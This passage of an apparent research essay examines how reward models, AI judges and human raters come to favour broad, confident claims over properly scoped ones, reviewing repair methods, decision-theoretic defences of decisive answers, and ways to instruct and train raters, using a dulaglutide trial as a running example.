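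Four of these five reward models were close to the state of the art, so the penalty isn't limited to outdated ones. But Gaertig and Simmons found that people also dislike hedges like "I'm not entirely sure." Testing a range such as "between 0.8 and 1.9 points" would show whether reward models penalize all uncertainty or only uncertainty that sounds like ignorance.

### What AI judges prefer

AI systems now supply many of the preferences used in training, so a preference for overclaiming could enter training without coming from a human rater. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic (a general claim with no qualifier) in about half of its responses to a question about wording, and models trained on its judgments could learn to make the same choice.

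Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, measured how far assertive wording can mislead a judge. They used pairs in which people had identified the better answer. A language model made the better answer sound less assertive and the worse one more assertive, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 351. The researchers did the same with concrete detail, adding figures and technical terms to the worse answer. The table shows what share of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

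| Judge | Type | Assertive wording | Concrete detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General language model | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General language model | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General language model | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| Prometheus 7B | Language model trained to judge | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 6.3% | 7.9% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 8B) | Reward model | 21.6% | 18.3% |

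Stronger judges did much better, and so did the newer Skywork reward model, which was trained on more and cleaner data. Some of the lowest rates may be mostly chance. Across all 12 biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. Prometheus changed 1,251 from right to wrong and 352 from wrong to right.

The older Skywork model is one of the four that, on average, favoured vague answers in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, but added detail could mislead it too. A long list of topics and a string of exact figures can both look thorough, so a reward model might reward either. Rewarding exact figures is more likely to encourage overclaiming.

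The way an AI judge is prompted also affects how much it favors assertive answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made one of two answers more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this made a verdict for that answer 4 to 11 percentage points more likely. One alternative way of prompting cut the shift to at most two points, while another raised it to between 8 and 14. The paper suggests that an assertive tone earned the answer undeserved credit for qualities such as fluency and authority.

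Many of these tests use cruder language than a real summary would. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the false answer begins "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously". A judge can learn to penalize words like "indisputable" and still accept "dulaglutide is safe", which contains no such wording.

The newest judges seem harder to sway, at least by the cues researchers have tested. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran nine bias tests on seven language models, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Older judges were known to change their verdicts when the two answers swapped places, but the 2026 models hardly ever did. None of the nine tests covered assertiveness or breadth.

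The researchers also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. These models are 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, which makes them attractive for labelling preference data, but they were also more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Emotional tone is different from assertiveness, but developers who switch to cheaper judges may bring back a sensitivity to tone that the best language models have largely lost.

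An AI judge may reach the wrong verdict even when it can check the evidence. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database and confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows correctly, but then failed the program because a supposed expert had wrongly flagged the run. An AI judge given the full report of a trial may therefore still not penalize a summary that goes beyond the report.

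### Repairing the reward model

Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. In one, they trained the reward model further on copies of the same answer with different confidence scores, teaching it to prefer high confidence on answers that had won their comparison and low confidence on answers that had lost. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during tuning:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

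Here r is the answer's score with the confidence statement removed, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 points. If it scores one point below average, a stated confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.8 points, while 0.1 adds 0.8.

Compared with ordinary tuning, retraining the reward model lowered calibration error in 23 of the 24 comparisons, and adjusting the scores lowered it in all 24. On grade-school math problems with step-by-step answers, the Llama model's error was 0.26 with ordinary tuning, 0.19 with the retrained reward model and 0.15 with the adjusted scores. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

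Neither correction uses the true answers, and each assumes that a high-scoring or winning answer deserves confidence. If a reward model already gives LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide an above-average score, the adjustment increases the language model's reward for sounding sure of it. These methods can align confidence with the reward model's scores, but they can't correct scores that favor broad claims. Rewards tied directly to correctness avoid this problem.

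Bharadwaj and colleagues aimed to reduce the reward models' preference for each feature directly. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the other as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these counterexamples per feature, in some cases with extra pairs from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | Change in skew, points (95% confidence interval) | Change in miscalibration, points (95% confidence interval) |
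|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

The counterexamples worked well for vagueness and jargon. For lists and agreement, the models moved slightly further from human choices, though chance could explain both changes. The models had already chosen answers with lists about as often as people did, and agreeable answers less often, so training them against these features pushed them too far. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

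Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal state instead. They average that state over many hedged answers and over the same answers without hedges. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents hedging, and they remove the state's component along it before the model computes its score. After this edit, all five reward models penalized hedges less. The models still tended to prefer unhedged answers on questions they could judge correctly, but they preferred hedged answers on questions where they had been wrong.

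The method worked less consistently on stated confidence, which the researchers labelled low, medium or high. For one Skywork model, the correlation between the confidence it preferred and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, the same full-strength edit cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, probably because it removed useful information along with the bias. Similarly, Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models trained not to favour long answers sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

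Fixing one bias can also worsen another. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. The penalty may have led the model to drop hedges. It might also remove limits such as "through 26 weeks", but the researchers did not measure the scope of the model's claims.

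Without the length penalty, tuning changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The reward model had penalized hedges in the tests by Fein and colleagues, so confidence should have risen according to the amplification formula. Training lasted only 600 steps, and earlier preference tuning of the language model may have already produced much of the effect. Whatever the reason, tuning with a biased reward model does not always make a language model more confident.

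Developers who test a repair only on a fixed set of answers can miss such side effects, because tuning leads the language model to write answers outside the set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful repair from one that has moved the bias elsewhere. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed included a measurement of the language model's confidence after tuning.

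The counterexample method could be adapted to scope. A developer could take the losing summary of a trial, have a language model remove the details about patients, doses and period, and train the reward model to prefer the winning summary to the edited one. As with lists and length, the reward model could overcorrect. If it learned to favor "in this trial" everywhere, it would also score a narrow answer higher when ten trials support the broad one. To prevent this, some training pairs would need the broad answer as the winner.

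## When a broad, decisive answer is the better one

Training a reward model to prefer narrower answers helps only if raters were wrong to prefer broad ones. The rater hypothesis assumes they were, but people usually ask because they have a decision to make. Someone who asks about dulaglutide today is probably not one of the 154 patients in the trial. A report strictly limited to those patients and the trial's 26 weeks would give a parent no guidance about their own child. The investigators also generalized when they wrote about youths with type 2 diabetes.

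Philosophers of science have a similar defence of broad claims. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Manski (2026) cites the philosopher Kyle Stanford's remark that most thinkers see no reason to "believe the least we can get away with" when the evidence entitles them to believe more. Manski disagrees with them, at least where people will act on the belief.

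### Why scientists write in generics

Generics leave open how many cases they cover. Lemeire, in *Why Use Generic Language in Science?*, argues that scientists use them mainly to link a property to a "scientific kind", a category that is useful for a field's explanations and predictions, rather than to count cases. Gold is such a kind because all gold behaves alike under the same conditions.

A generic statement therefore implies different things in different fields. When physicists write "sound waves carry gravitational mass", they mean every sound wave. But when psychologists write "Americans overestimate social class mobility", they mean the average estimate is too high, which could be true even if many Americans underestimate it.

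Generics also let scientists agree on a broad point while its details remain open. According to Lemeire, nobody yet knows the precise conditions under which sound waves carry gravitational mass. A physicist who added conditions to that claim to seem careful would be claiming to know more than one who left them out. Claveau and Girard (2019), in *Generic Generalizations in Science*, argue that an important class of scientific generalizations consists of generics, though these are usually understood as laws that hold "other things being equal". If so, a language model that avoided generics would have trouble stating much of what science has found.

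Lemeire also describes the drawbacks of generics. A generic about "people" implies that people in general are the right category, yet 94% of the psychology papers in one sample studied only participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Novices may also misread a generic because they don't know the field's conventions. In *Constraints on generality*, Wilson adds that the public may lose confidence in science when it learns how much a conclusion depends on conditions that a generic left out. However, *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reviews recent studies that challenge the view that generics lead people to overgeneralize.

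The defence works better for journal articles than for chatbots, because Lemeire's account is about experts writing for other experts in their field. A diabetes researcher will read "dulaglutide lowers blood sugar" as describing an average difference from placebo, but a patient may read it as a prediction about their own blood sugar.

*Difference is resource, not failure* applies an observation by the philosopher J. L. Austin to generics. The statement that Lord Raglan won the battle is acceptable in a schoolbook but would be somewhat exaggerated elsewhere. Likewise, whether a broad answer is acceptable depends on how its readers will use it.

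### When "take it" pays

Suppose a treatment is worth +10 to a reader if it works and −20 if it does not, and going without it is worth 0. If it works for a share p of readers, the advice "take it" is worth on average

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Suppose that advice to use a treatment gains readers 10 points if the treatment works for them and loses them 20 if it doesn't. The advice then helps on average only if the treatment works for more than two thirds of readers. If it works for 80%, readers gain an average of 4 points each. If it works for 60%, they lose an average of 2 points each, even though the advice helps most of them.

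The threshold depends on how much harm a failed treatment does. If a failure lost only 5 points, "take it" would be worth saying whenever the treatment worked for more than a third of readers. Recommending a cheap, harmless remedy to everyone can therefore be good advice even on evidence that would be far too weak for a risky drug.

A short condition can make the advice better or worse. In the table, half the readers are under 60 and half are older, and everyone follows the advice.

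| Works for readers under 60 | Works for older readers | Value of "Take it" | Value of "Take it if you are under 60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | −2 | +3.5 |
| 95% | 65% | +4 | +4.25 |
| 90% | 70% | +4 | +3.5 |

In the first row, the condition turns harmful advice into good advice. In the second, it makes little difference. In the third, it does harm because it steers older readers away from a treatment that would have helped them by an average of 1 point each. If the trial had enrolled only people under 60, an answer limited to them would be correct, but a rater who chose the broad answer would have picked the better advice.

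Often nobody knows the success rate. If 80% and 60% are equally likely, "take it" is worth 1 point on average, so it is still good advice for someone who must choose today. Someone who could find out the rate first would take the treatment only if it were 80%, and would average 2 points. For that reader, the bare advice omits the fact that checking first is worth up to 1 point.

### The case against unearned certainty

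Manski has argued for years that policy advisers hide this kind of uncertainty. His *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) criticizes confident predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions or leaps of logic. The practices he lists include "wishful extrapolation" (using untenable assumptions to extend a result) and "media overreach" (reporting an analysis too early or exaggerating it).

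Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed US laws would cost. In 2017 it predicted that a health care bill would reduce federal deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Another economist had written that, for similar estimates of tax changes, the honest figure could often be half or twice the published one. If this prediction was equally uncertain, the range would be about $170 billion to $670 billion. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure.

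Manski also warns that planners who take such predictions as accurate will overlook ways of coping with uncertainty, such as spreading the risk. Suppose a health agency must decide how many patients should get the treatment in the example, without knowing whether it works for 80% or 60%. Compared with the best choice, treating everyone loses 2 points per patient if the rate is 60%, and treating nobody loses 4 points if it is 80%. Treating two thirds of the patients limits the loss to 1.33 points in either case. An agency told only that the treatment works would have no reason to consider treating some patients and not others.

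Manski objects to treating trial results as predictions for ordinary patients. Trial participants are volunteers, usually without other illnesses, and they may receive more intensive care. Researchers also often measure a stand-in for what patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. The dulaglutide trial's main measure, glycated haemoglobin, was also a stand-in.

But Manski is just as critical of researchers who avoid the problem by reporting only on their participants. He thinks they sacrifice relevance for certainty. A chatbot does the same when it answers a parent's question only with what happened "in this trial of 154 patients".

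In *Personalized Patient Care under Uncertainty*, Manski (2024) states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. He therefore recommends that researchers start with assumptions weak enough to believe, even if these give only a range of estimates for the population of interest.

Suppose a trial finds that the treatment works for 90% of people under 60, who make up 80% of readers, and nobody has tested it on older people. If the result holds for younger readers, the treatment works for between 72% and 92% of all readers. Both figures are above two thirds, so the advice "take it" is beneficial on average, however well the treatment works in older people. If only half of the readers were under 60, the range would be 45% to 95%, and whether the advice was beneficial on average would depend on how well the treatment works in older people.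 Even in the first case, older readers need to know that nobody has tested the treatment on people their age.

### Clients who want one number

The usual reply to Manski is that decision-makers want a single number. Economists tell a story in which President Lyndon Johnson rejected a forecaster's range, saying that ranges were for cattle. When Manski presented early results in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a point estimate and that he couldn't give them a range.

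Manski first considers whether people are psychologically unable to cope with uncertainty. He notes that at most about 7% of people ever have generalized anxiety disorder, which includes a clinical intolerance of uncertainty. This is a weak answer, because people can prefer a confident adviser without having a disorder, as most of the students in Price and Stone's experiments did. A better answer is Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people don't rate advice lower for giving a range. Still, a range may not improve the decision. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) examine a method that gives people a set of predictions instead of one, and conclude that its value for human decisions remains elusive.

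A second argument for a single number is that it saves effort. Manski works out when acting as if the most likely case were certain does no harm. Score every outcome from 0 to 1. Let α be the probability of the likely case, and d the lead of the best action over the next best in that case. Considering the other cases cannot improve the choice if

α × d ≥ 1 − α

If the likely case has a probability of 90%, a lead of about 0.11 is enough, but at 60% the lead would have to be 0.67. A decisive answer can therefore safely omit an unlikely exception when its advice is clearly the best in the likely case. But if the exception could kill someone, death becomes the bottom of the scale. The differences between ordinary outcomes are then a small fraction of the scale, and the rule seldom justifies omitting the exception.

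Manski accepts that some institutions need a single figure. The US government, for example, needs one population figure for each state to divide seats in the House of Representatives. Even then, he wants agencies to explain how they reached the figure and how far off it might be. *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2019), the published version of the same paper, concludes that expressing such certainty "at most has appeal in limited contexts".

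### Qualifications that change what someone does

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, says a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. It ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A rater who prefers the unhedged version of a correct answer therefore agrees with OpenAI's ranking.

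The rule separates useful qualifications from protective ones. A qualification is useful if it changes what at least one reader should do, including whether to seek more information. One that changes nothing and mainly shields the writer from blame is protective. "See a doctor" is useful after a list of danger signs, but usually protective at the end of every answer about health.

Consider three answers to the question "Does dulaglutide work for children with type 2 diabetes?"

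- **Broad:** "Yes. Dulaglutide lowers blood sugar in children with type 2 diabetes."
- **Hedged:** "Studies suggest that dulaglutide may help some children with type 2 diabetes, but results vary and more research is needed."
- **Conditional:** "Yes, from the age of ten. Children should not take it if they or a family member have had medullary thyroid cancer."

The table shows what a parent relying on each answer would probably do.

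| Answer | Hedges | Child aged 8 | Child aged 14 | Child aged 14 whose mother had medullary thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0 | Ask for the drug | Ask for the drug | Ask for the drug |
| Hedged | 5 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Conditional | 0 | Ask about other treatments | Ask for the drug | Ask about other treatments |

According to the FDA's label, only the conditional answer leads all three parents to the right choice. The broad answer is right for one parent and wrong for two, although the prescribing doctor would probably catch both mistakes. The hedged answer contains nothing false, but its five hedges apply equally to every child, so they don't help any parent choose.

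The phrase "through 26 weeks" is harder to classify. A parent deciding whether to start treatment would probably make the same choice without it, since a doctor will keep checking the child's blood sugar. But a researcher comparing trials of different lengths could draw the wrong conclusion if it were missing. Leaving it out may therefore be harmless in advice but a fault in a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries, and a model writing one is usually not told who will read it or why. This makes the defence of broad answers weaker for the overclaiming they measured than for direct questions from people with a choice to make.

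### When the rater is right

A rater is right to prefer the decisive answer if following it would leave readers better off overall than following the other answer, counting the harm to readers for whom it is wrong. The answer should also include any short condition that would lead some readers to a better choice. Raters' preference for actionable steps is often reasonable by this standard.

The first premise of the rater hypothesis, that raters choose the broader answer even when the narrower one is correct, therefore needs a further condition. Both answers may be correct, and then the broader one may be more useful. Choosing it is a mistake only if the evidence doesn't support the extra breadth or if the broader answer leaves out something readers need. Few raters can judge this from the two answers alone, because they would have to know how well the result holds outside the study and how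 much harm a wrong answer would do.

Counting hedges can't settle it either. By that measure, the hedged answer about dulaglutide would be the most careful of the three and the other two would be equal, although only one of those two leaves out the age limit and the cancer warning. A rater who marks down "suggest" and "may" could be rewarding either of them. Even identically worded answers can differ in quality, since "take it" is good advice when the treatment works for 80% of readers but bad when it works for 60%.

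## Changing who rates, what they are asked and how they are trained

The same sentence about dulaglutide can be supported by one source but too broad for another, so raters can reward the right breadth only if they have the source, know what to check in it and have time to check. Developers can rewrite the instructions, change the questions on the rating form, train the raters, or hire and equip them differently.

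### What the instructions ask for

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they compared answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The truthfulness instructions warned against summaries with made-up details. That warning covers an invented side effect but not the omission of a time limit such as "through 26 weeks", because the omission adds no made-up detail.

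OpenAI also chose its raters partly by how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own. This kind of screening favors raters who share the researchers' blind spots. If the researchers had overlooked sweeping claims, a candidate who marked such claims down would have looked like a worse rater.

Some recent instructions are much stricter. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges, raters compare two answers on five separate criteria, check facts in reliable sources and write two or three sentences on each criterion. They reject a pair if judging it requires specialized knowledge, fact-checking takes more than 15 minutes or they don't feel confident. These rules keep guesses out of the data, but they would probably exclude most summaries of medical trials, where Peters and Chin-Yee found the most broadening.

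Other rating criteria give less weight to truth. The raters in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) scored answers on fluency, relevance and substance, in that order of importance. Substance meant that an answer was meaningful, insightful or interesting, and a sweeping claim can easily be all three.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) comes closest to asking about overclaiming. Its honesty template, apparently meant for AI judges, scores answers on whether their confidence matches their correctness. Answers that name the doubtful part score higher than those that express general doubt. But a summary could earn full marks for a confident, correct statement that the trial didn't test. For example, "dulaglutide controls blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes" is correct, but it overclaims if the trial enrolled only people aged 17 or younger.

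None of these criteria includes whether a claim covers more people, conditions or time than its evidence does. A developer could add a one-line question about this, but raters would still need the source to answer it.

### Separate questions for accuracy and usefulness

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that when raters see only the word "helpful", one may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always takes it to mean actionable will make the same choices every time and look reliable, so repeating the question can't reveal the misunderstanding.

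A rating form could ask separately whether each answer stays within the source and how useful it is. The developer could then use the usefulness scores only to choose between answers that stay within the source, so an overclaim would not win just because raters liked it.

A rater's general impression can weaken this remedy by colouring every score, as it seemed to for Hosking and colleagues' workers. The study's results suggest that the form should ask about errors first.

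Asking raters to point to the error makes the task more concrete. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues propose having crowd workers mark specific errors in machine-written text. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), raters judged one line of an answer at a time, with the rest visible in grey. To help raters catch errors of scope, the form would also have to show the matching passage of the source, because raters cannot highlight a limit that the summary left out.

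### Choices that express no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds and suggest a different treatment for each. The examples below apply their scheme to two summaries of a trial.

| Kind of response | What the rater might be doing | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no view and picks one to finish the task | Exclude it or give it less weight |
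| Constructed preference | Decides on the spot because the word "effective" stands out | Improve the question and interpret the choice with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the scale or skips an answer | Fix the form or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Wants the narrower summary and would choose it again next week | Use it for training |

To see what such failures look like in practice, the researchers examined 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person gave the same answer to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the counts don't show how common each kind is among all ratings.

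Developers can't easily identify inconsistent raters from their backgrounds. In a second dataset, about harmful requests, demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Developers would have to test raters by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that doing this everywhere would cost too much, and suggest a small set of repeats. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Filtering would not remove a steady preference for broad answers, because raters with that preference would rate repeated items consistently.

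### An "unsure" option and more time

Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically. It could do the same for preference data. Suppose the broader of two answers overclaims. Three raters in ten check the source, and they choose the broad answer 20% of the time. The other seven judge by tone and choose it 65% of the time. The broad answer then gets 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.65, or about 52%, of the choices.

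If 44% of the raters who judge by tone tick "unsure" instead, the broad answer wins only 45% of the remaining choices, and a reward model would learn to score the narrow one higher. If only 3% tick it, the broad answer's share stays at 51%. These percentages come from the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which 44% of answers were "I don't know" without AI advice and 3% were with it. Raters always see an AI's answer, so their rate may be closer to 3%. A form that asks which passage of the source supports the choice would depend less on whether raters feel unsure.

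Finding the passage takes time. Raters in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) typically spent two to five minutes on each item, scoring each quality on a separate slider. At £13 an hour, roughly what Hosking and colleagues' workers earned, five minutes costs about £1.10 and a quarter of an hour £3.25. None of these studies varied only the rating time, so they don't show how many more overclaims raters would catch with the extra ten minutes.

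### Practice on examples with agreed scores

Personnel psychologists have long faced a similar problem with managers who rate employees. They first taught raters to avoid common errors, such as giving everyone high marks, which made those errors rarer but hardly improved accuracy. *Time To Change the Bathwater* (Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1980 paper in which Bernardin and Pence reported that rater training could create new response habits and make ratings less accurate. Telling raters of language models not to favour confident answers could fail in the same way if they start favouring hedged ones instead.

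Frame-of-reference training, which Bernardin and Buckley proposed in 1981, gives raters a shared standard instead of a list of errors to avoid. In a typical session of about 45 minutes, a trainer defines each quality, such as leadership, and describes behaviour at different points on the scale. The trainees watch a video of someone at work, score that person and discuss their scores. The trainer then gives the target score for each quality and explains it.

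In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined more than four times as many studies as a 1994 review and concluded that the training method makes ratings more accurate. The gain varied with the measure of accuracy and was among the largest for differential accuracy, which is how well raters tell stronger performers from weaker ones on each quality. That measure is the closest to choosing between two answers.

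Training seems to make raters more accurate mainly through practice and feedback. *Rater training* compared parts of the training and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on those ratings improved it further. The taught content made raters agree more with one another but did not improve their accuracy.

High agreement can therefore be misleading, because raters can learn to agree on a standard that readers don't share. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers coded models' answers for how certain they sounded. Their agreement was poor at first, with a kappa of 0.498, but became perfect after they re-read the definitions and scored the answers again. Those definitions put a plain statement in the middle category, "qualified". The *ActiveUltraFeedback* template treats the same statement as confident, as did the readers Zhou and colleagues tested.

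Laypeople can learn a fairly subtle standard, though. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two lay raters scored 191 items after studying a scoring guide and worked examples and taking a comprehension check. Their average scores closely matched the researchers' scores, with kappas between 0.82 and 0.90. However, the study had only two lay raters and no untrained raters for comparison.

None of these studies trained raters to notice overbroad scope. The nearest precedent is the coding in Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment, in which researchers rather than newly trained raters applied fixed criteria.

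### When brief training fails

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested much shorter training on a different task. They asked crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Each worker judged five texts. Some workers got no training. The others got written advice, three practice texts with explained answers, or three practice pairs, each with one human and one machine text.

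| Training | Correct judgments | Judgments marked "definitely" | Pay for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| Written advice | 52% | 49% | $1.25 |
| Practice texts | 55% | 65% | $1.75 |
| Practice pairs | 53% | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, and the improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes individually. Workers' confidence rose by about 14 points, but their accuracy rose by only five. The training did change what they looked at, since the share of their reasons about content rather than style or form rose from 25% to 50%, but they still hardly agreed with one another.

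Three practice texts are far less training than a 45-minute session, and telling human from machine writing may have been close to impossible. Workers cited formality, clarity and spelling mistakes as signs of both, so there may have been no dependable clue to learn. Scope is easier to teach in this respect, because raters can check whether a summary claims more than its source supports. For scope, the rise in confidence is the more worrying result, because a rater who feels trained may stop opening the source.

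The cost of training per extra correct judgment depends mostly on how long raters stay. The practice texts added $0.50 to each worker's pay and raised the number of correct judgments by about 0.25 per worker over five texts, so each extra correct judgment cost about $2. If workers kept improving on their untrained accuracy by the same margin over 500 texts, each extra correct judgment would cost about two cents.

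Some researchers select raters instead of training them. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15 candidates in each language rated how certain 15 answers sounded, and the researchers kept the six whose ratings were closest to their own. A similar test for scope would take little effort, but with only 15 items, scores would depend heavily on luck. On a test with right and wrong answers, a rater who is right 70% of the time could easily score 9 or 12 out of 15.

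### Experts, search engines and AI assistance

Specialists read generic statements in their own field more strictly than laypeople do, so they are an obvious choice to judge the scope of a medical summary. But they are expensive, and their knowledge can make them miss an overclaim. A diabetes specialist may approve a broad claim because other trials support it, even though the summary was supposed to report only one trial.

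Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gave raters better tools. Language models first wrote notes on each pair of answers, covering the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, what a good answer should have, and how to judge that pair. The raters could correct these notes. They had to use a search engine for fact-checking and could consult AI assistants, but they were not allowed to leave the decision to a model. They discarded pairs when they couldn't decide which answer was better.

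To find out which parts mattered, the researchers trained reward models on ratings made with different amounts of help. Each model's score is an average over several standard tests.

| What the raters had | Score |
|---|---|
| No new ratings | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and AI assistants | 74.2 |

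The same people rated a different set of pairs under each condition, and before the experiment those sets had produced models whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided ratings could therefore be due to the difference between sets. The 2.1-point gain from the last step is much harder to explain that way. But that step added search and AI assistants together, so the result doesn't show what either would do alone, and the tests don't measure scope.

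The assistance can also pass model preferences on to raters. If the notes on a pair call for a clear and comprehensive answer, raters may mark down the answer that mentions the age limit. For many factual pairs, a model also judged each answer correct or incorrect before the rater saw it. Raters may defer to that verdict as readily as people deferred to AI advice in other experiments.

An AI-written critique would be safer if it gave evidence instead of a verdict. It could list each limit stated in the source, quote the relevant passage and show whether each answer kept that limit. The rater would have to check only a few lines instead of a whole trial report. Liu and colleagues did not test such critiques. Their protocol took between ten seconds and five minutes per pair and cost $0.10 to $0.70. Fewer than 20 raters produced 2,000 to 3,000 ratings a week over about nine months.

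They also concluded that today's preference data don't account for how two answers differ, and that having models label those differences first might be more valuable. For scope, researchers can build the difference into the pair by making one answer broader than the other.

### A practice set for scope

Frame-of-reference training could be adapted by giving raters pairs that match in length, tone and usefulness but differ in how far they extend a finding. After each choice, the rater would see the agreed answer and the passage of the source that settles it. The dulaglutide trial enrolled patients aged 10 to 17, and other placebo-controlled trials enrolled adults, so the same two sentences can serve twice:

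- **Narrow:** "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in patients aged 10 to 17."
- **Broad:** "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo in patients aged 10 and over."

| Source the rater sees | Choice | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The trial in youths | Narrow or broad | Narrow |
| The trial in youths and the trials in adults | Narrow or broad | Broad |
| The trial in youths | Narrow, or broad with "the study suggests" in front | Narrow |
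| The trial in youths | Narrow, or narrow with "may have" before "controlled" | Narrow without the hedge |

In the second row, both sentences are true, but the narrow one needlessly leaves out adults. The wording doesn't reveal the right answer, so the rater has to read the source. The sentences in the last two rows deliberately differ in tone, to teach raters that a hedge doesn't fix an overbroad claim and that a clear result doesn't need one.

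Without pairs in which the broad answer is right, the training could seem to work while only replacing one habit with another. Compare three raters on a set in which each answer is right half the time:

| Rater | Picks narrow when narrow is right | Picks narrow when broad is right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards breadth and ignores the source | 42% | 42% | 50% |
| Leans towards narrowness and ignores the source | 80% | 80% | 50% |
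| Usually follows the source | 80% | 20% | 80% |

On a set made only of overclaims, the second and third raters would both score 80%, and the trainer couldn't tell them apart.

A real set should use invented drugs, so that nobody can rely on what they already know, and should vary doses, periods and comparisons as well as ages. Preparing it would take specialists' time, because several of them should agree on each answer before it becomes the standard. They might disagree about "controlled" versus "controls", and such pairs should be left out rather than settled by a vote.

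Matched pairs are also easier to judge than real ones. A rater who spots "and over" in a single sentence may miss it when comparing two 300-word answers with different layouts. Later rounds should reintroduce such differences, including well-organized answers that overclaim and clumsy ones that don't.

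## Rewarding claims that match their evidence

Trained raters who can see the source can reward claims of the right breadth, but their judgments reach the language model only through a reward model, which may distort them. A developer can also change the reward itself so that the language model gets a higher reward when its claims match the evidence.

### Paying for honest confidence

When developers train models on questions with known answers, they usually reward correctness alone, as most benchmarks do, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe an alternative from MIT called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and then states its confidence q, from 0 to 1. Its reward is

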